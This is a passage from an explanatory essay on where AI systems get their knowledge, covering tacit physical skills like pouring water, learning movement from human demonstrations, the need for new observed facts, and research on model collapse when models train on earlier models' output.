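The restriction is more noticeable where people never wrote down what they know. Most adults can pour water into a cup, but few could say how far to tilt the jug at each moment, and no one has needed written instructions. This may be why Astra can work out what to do with a cup but then fails to fill it. Engineers are supplying the missing information with recordings of people and of human-controlled robots, so machines are partly learning movement from us as well.

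Machines will also need new facts about the world, which somebody or something has to observe. A computer can check a mathematical proof without observing anything, but a claim about a drug has to be tested in a trial. The model that proposes the drug doesn't have to run the trial, and may only need to read the results.

Another difficulty could arise as models write more of the text that later models learn from. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each model learns only from the previous model's output, rare expressions disappear first and the text eventually turns to nonsense. In the same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that they could prevent this by adding each model's output to the original human text instead of replacing that text. So companies have good reason to keep human text, but they don't have to give every new model a body to avoid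 this problem.
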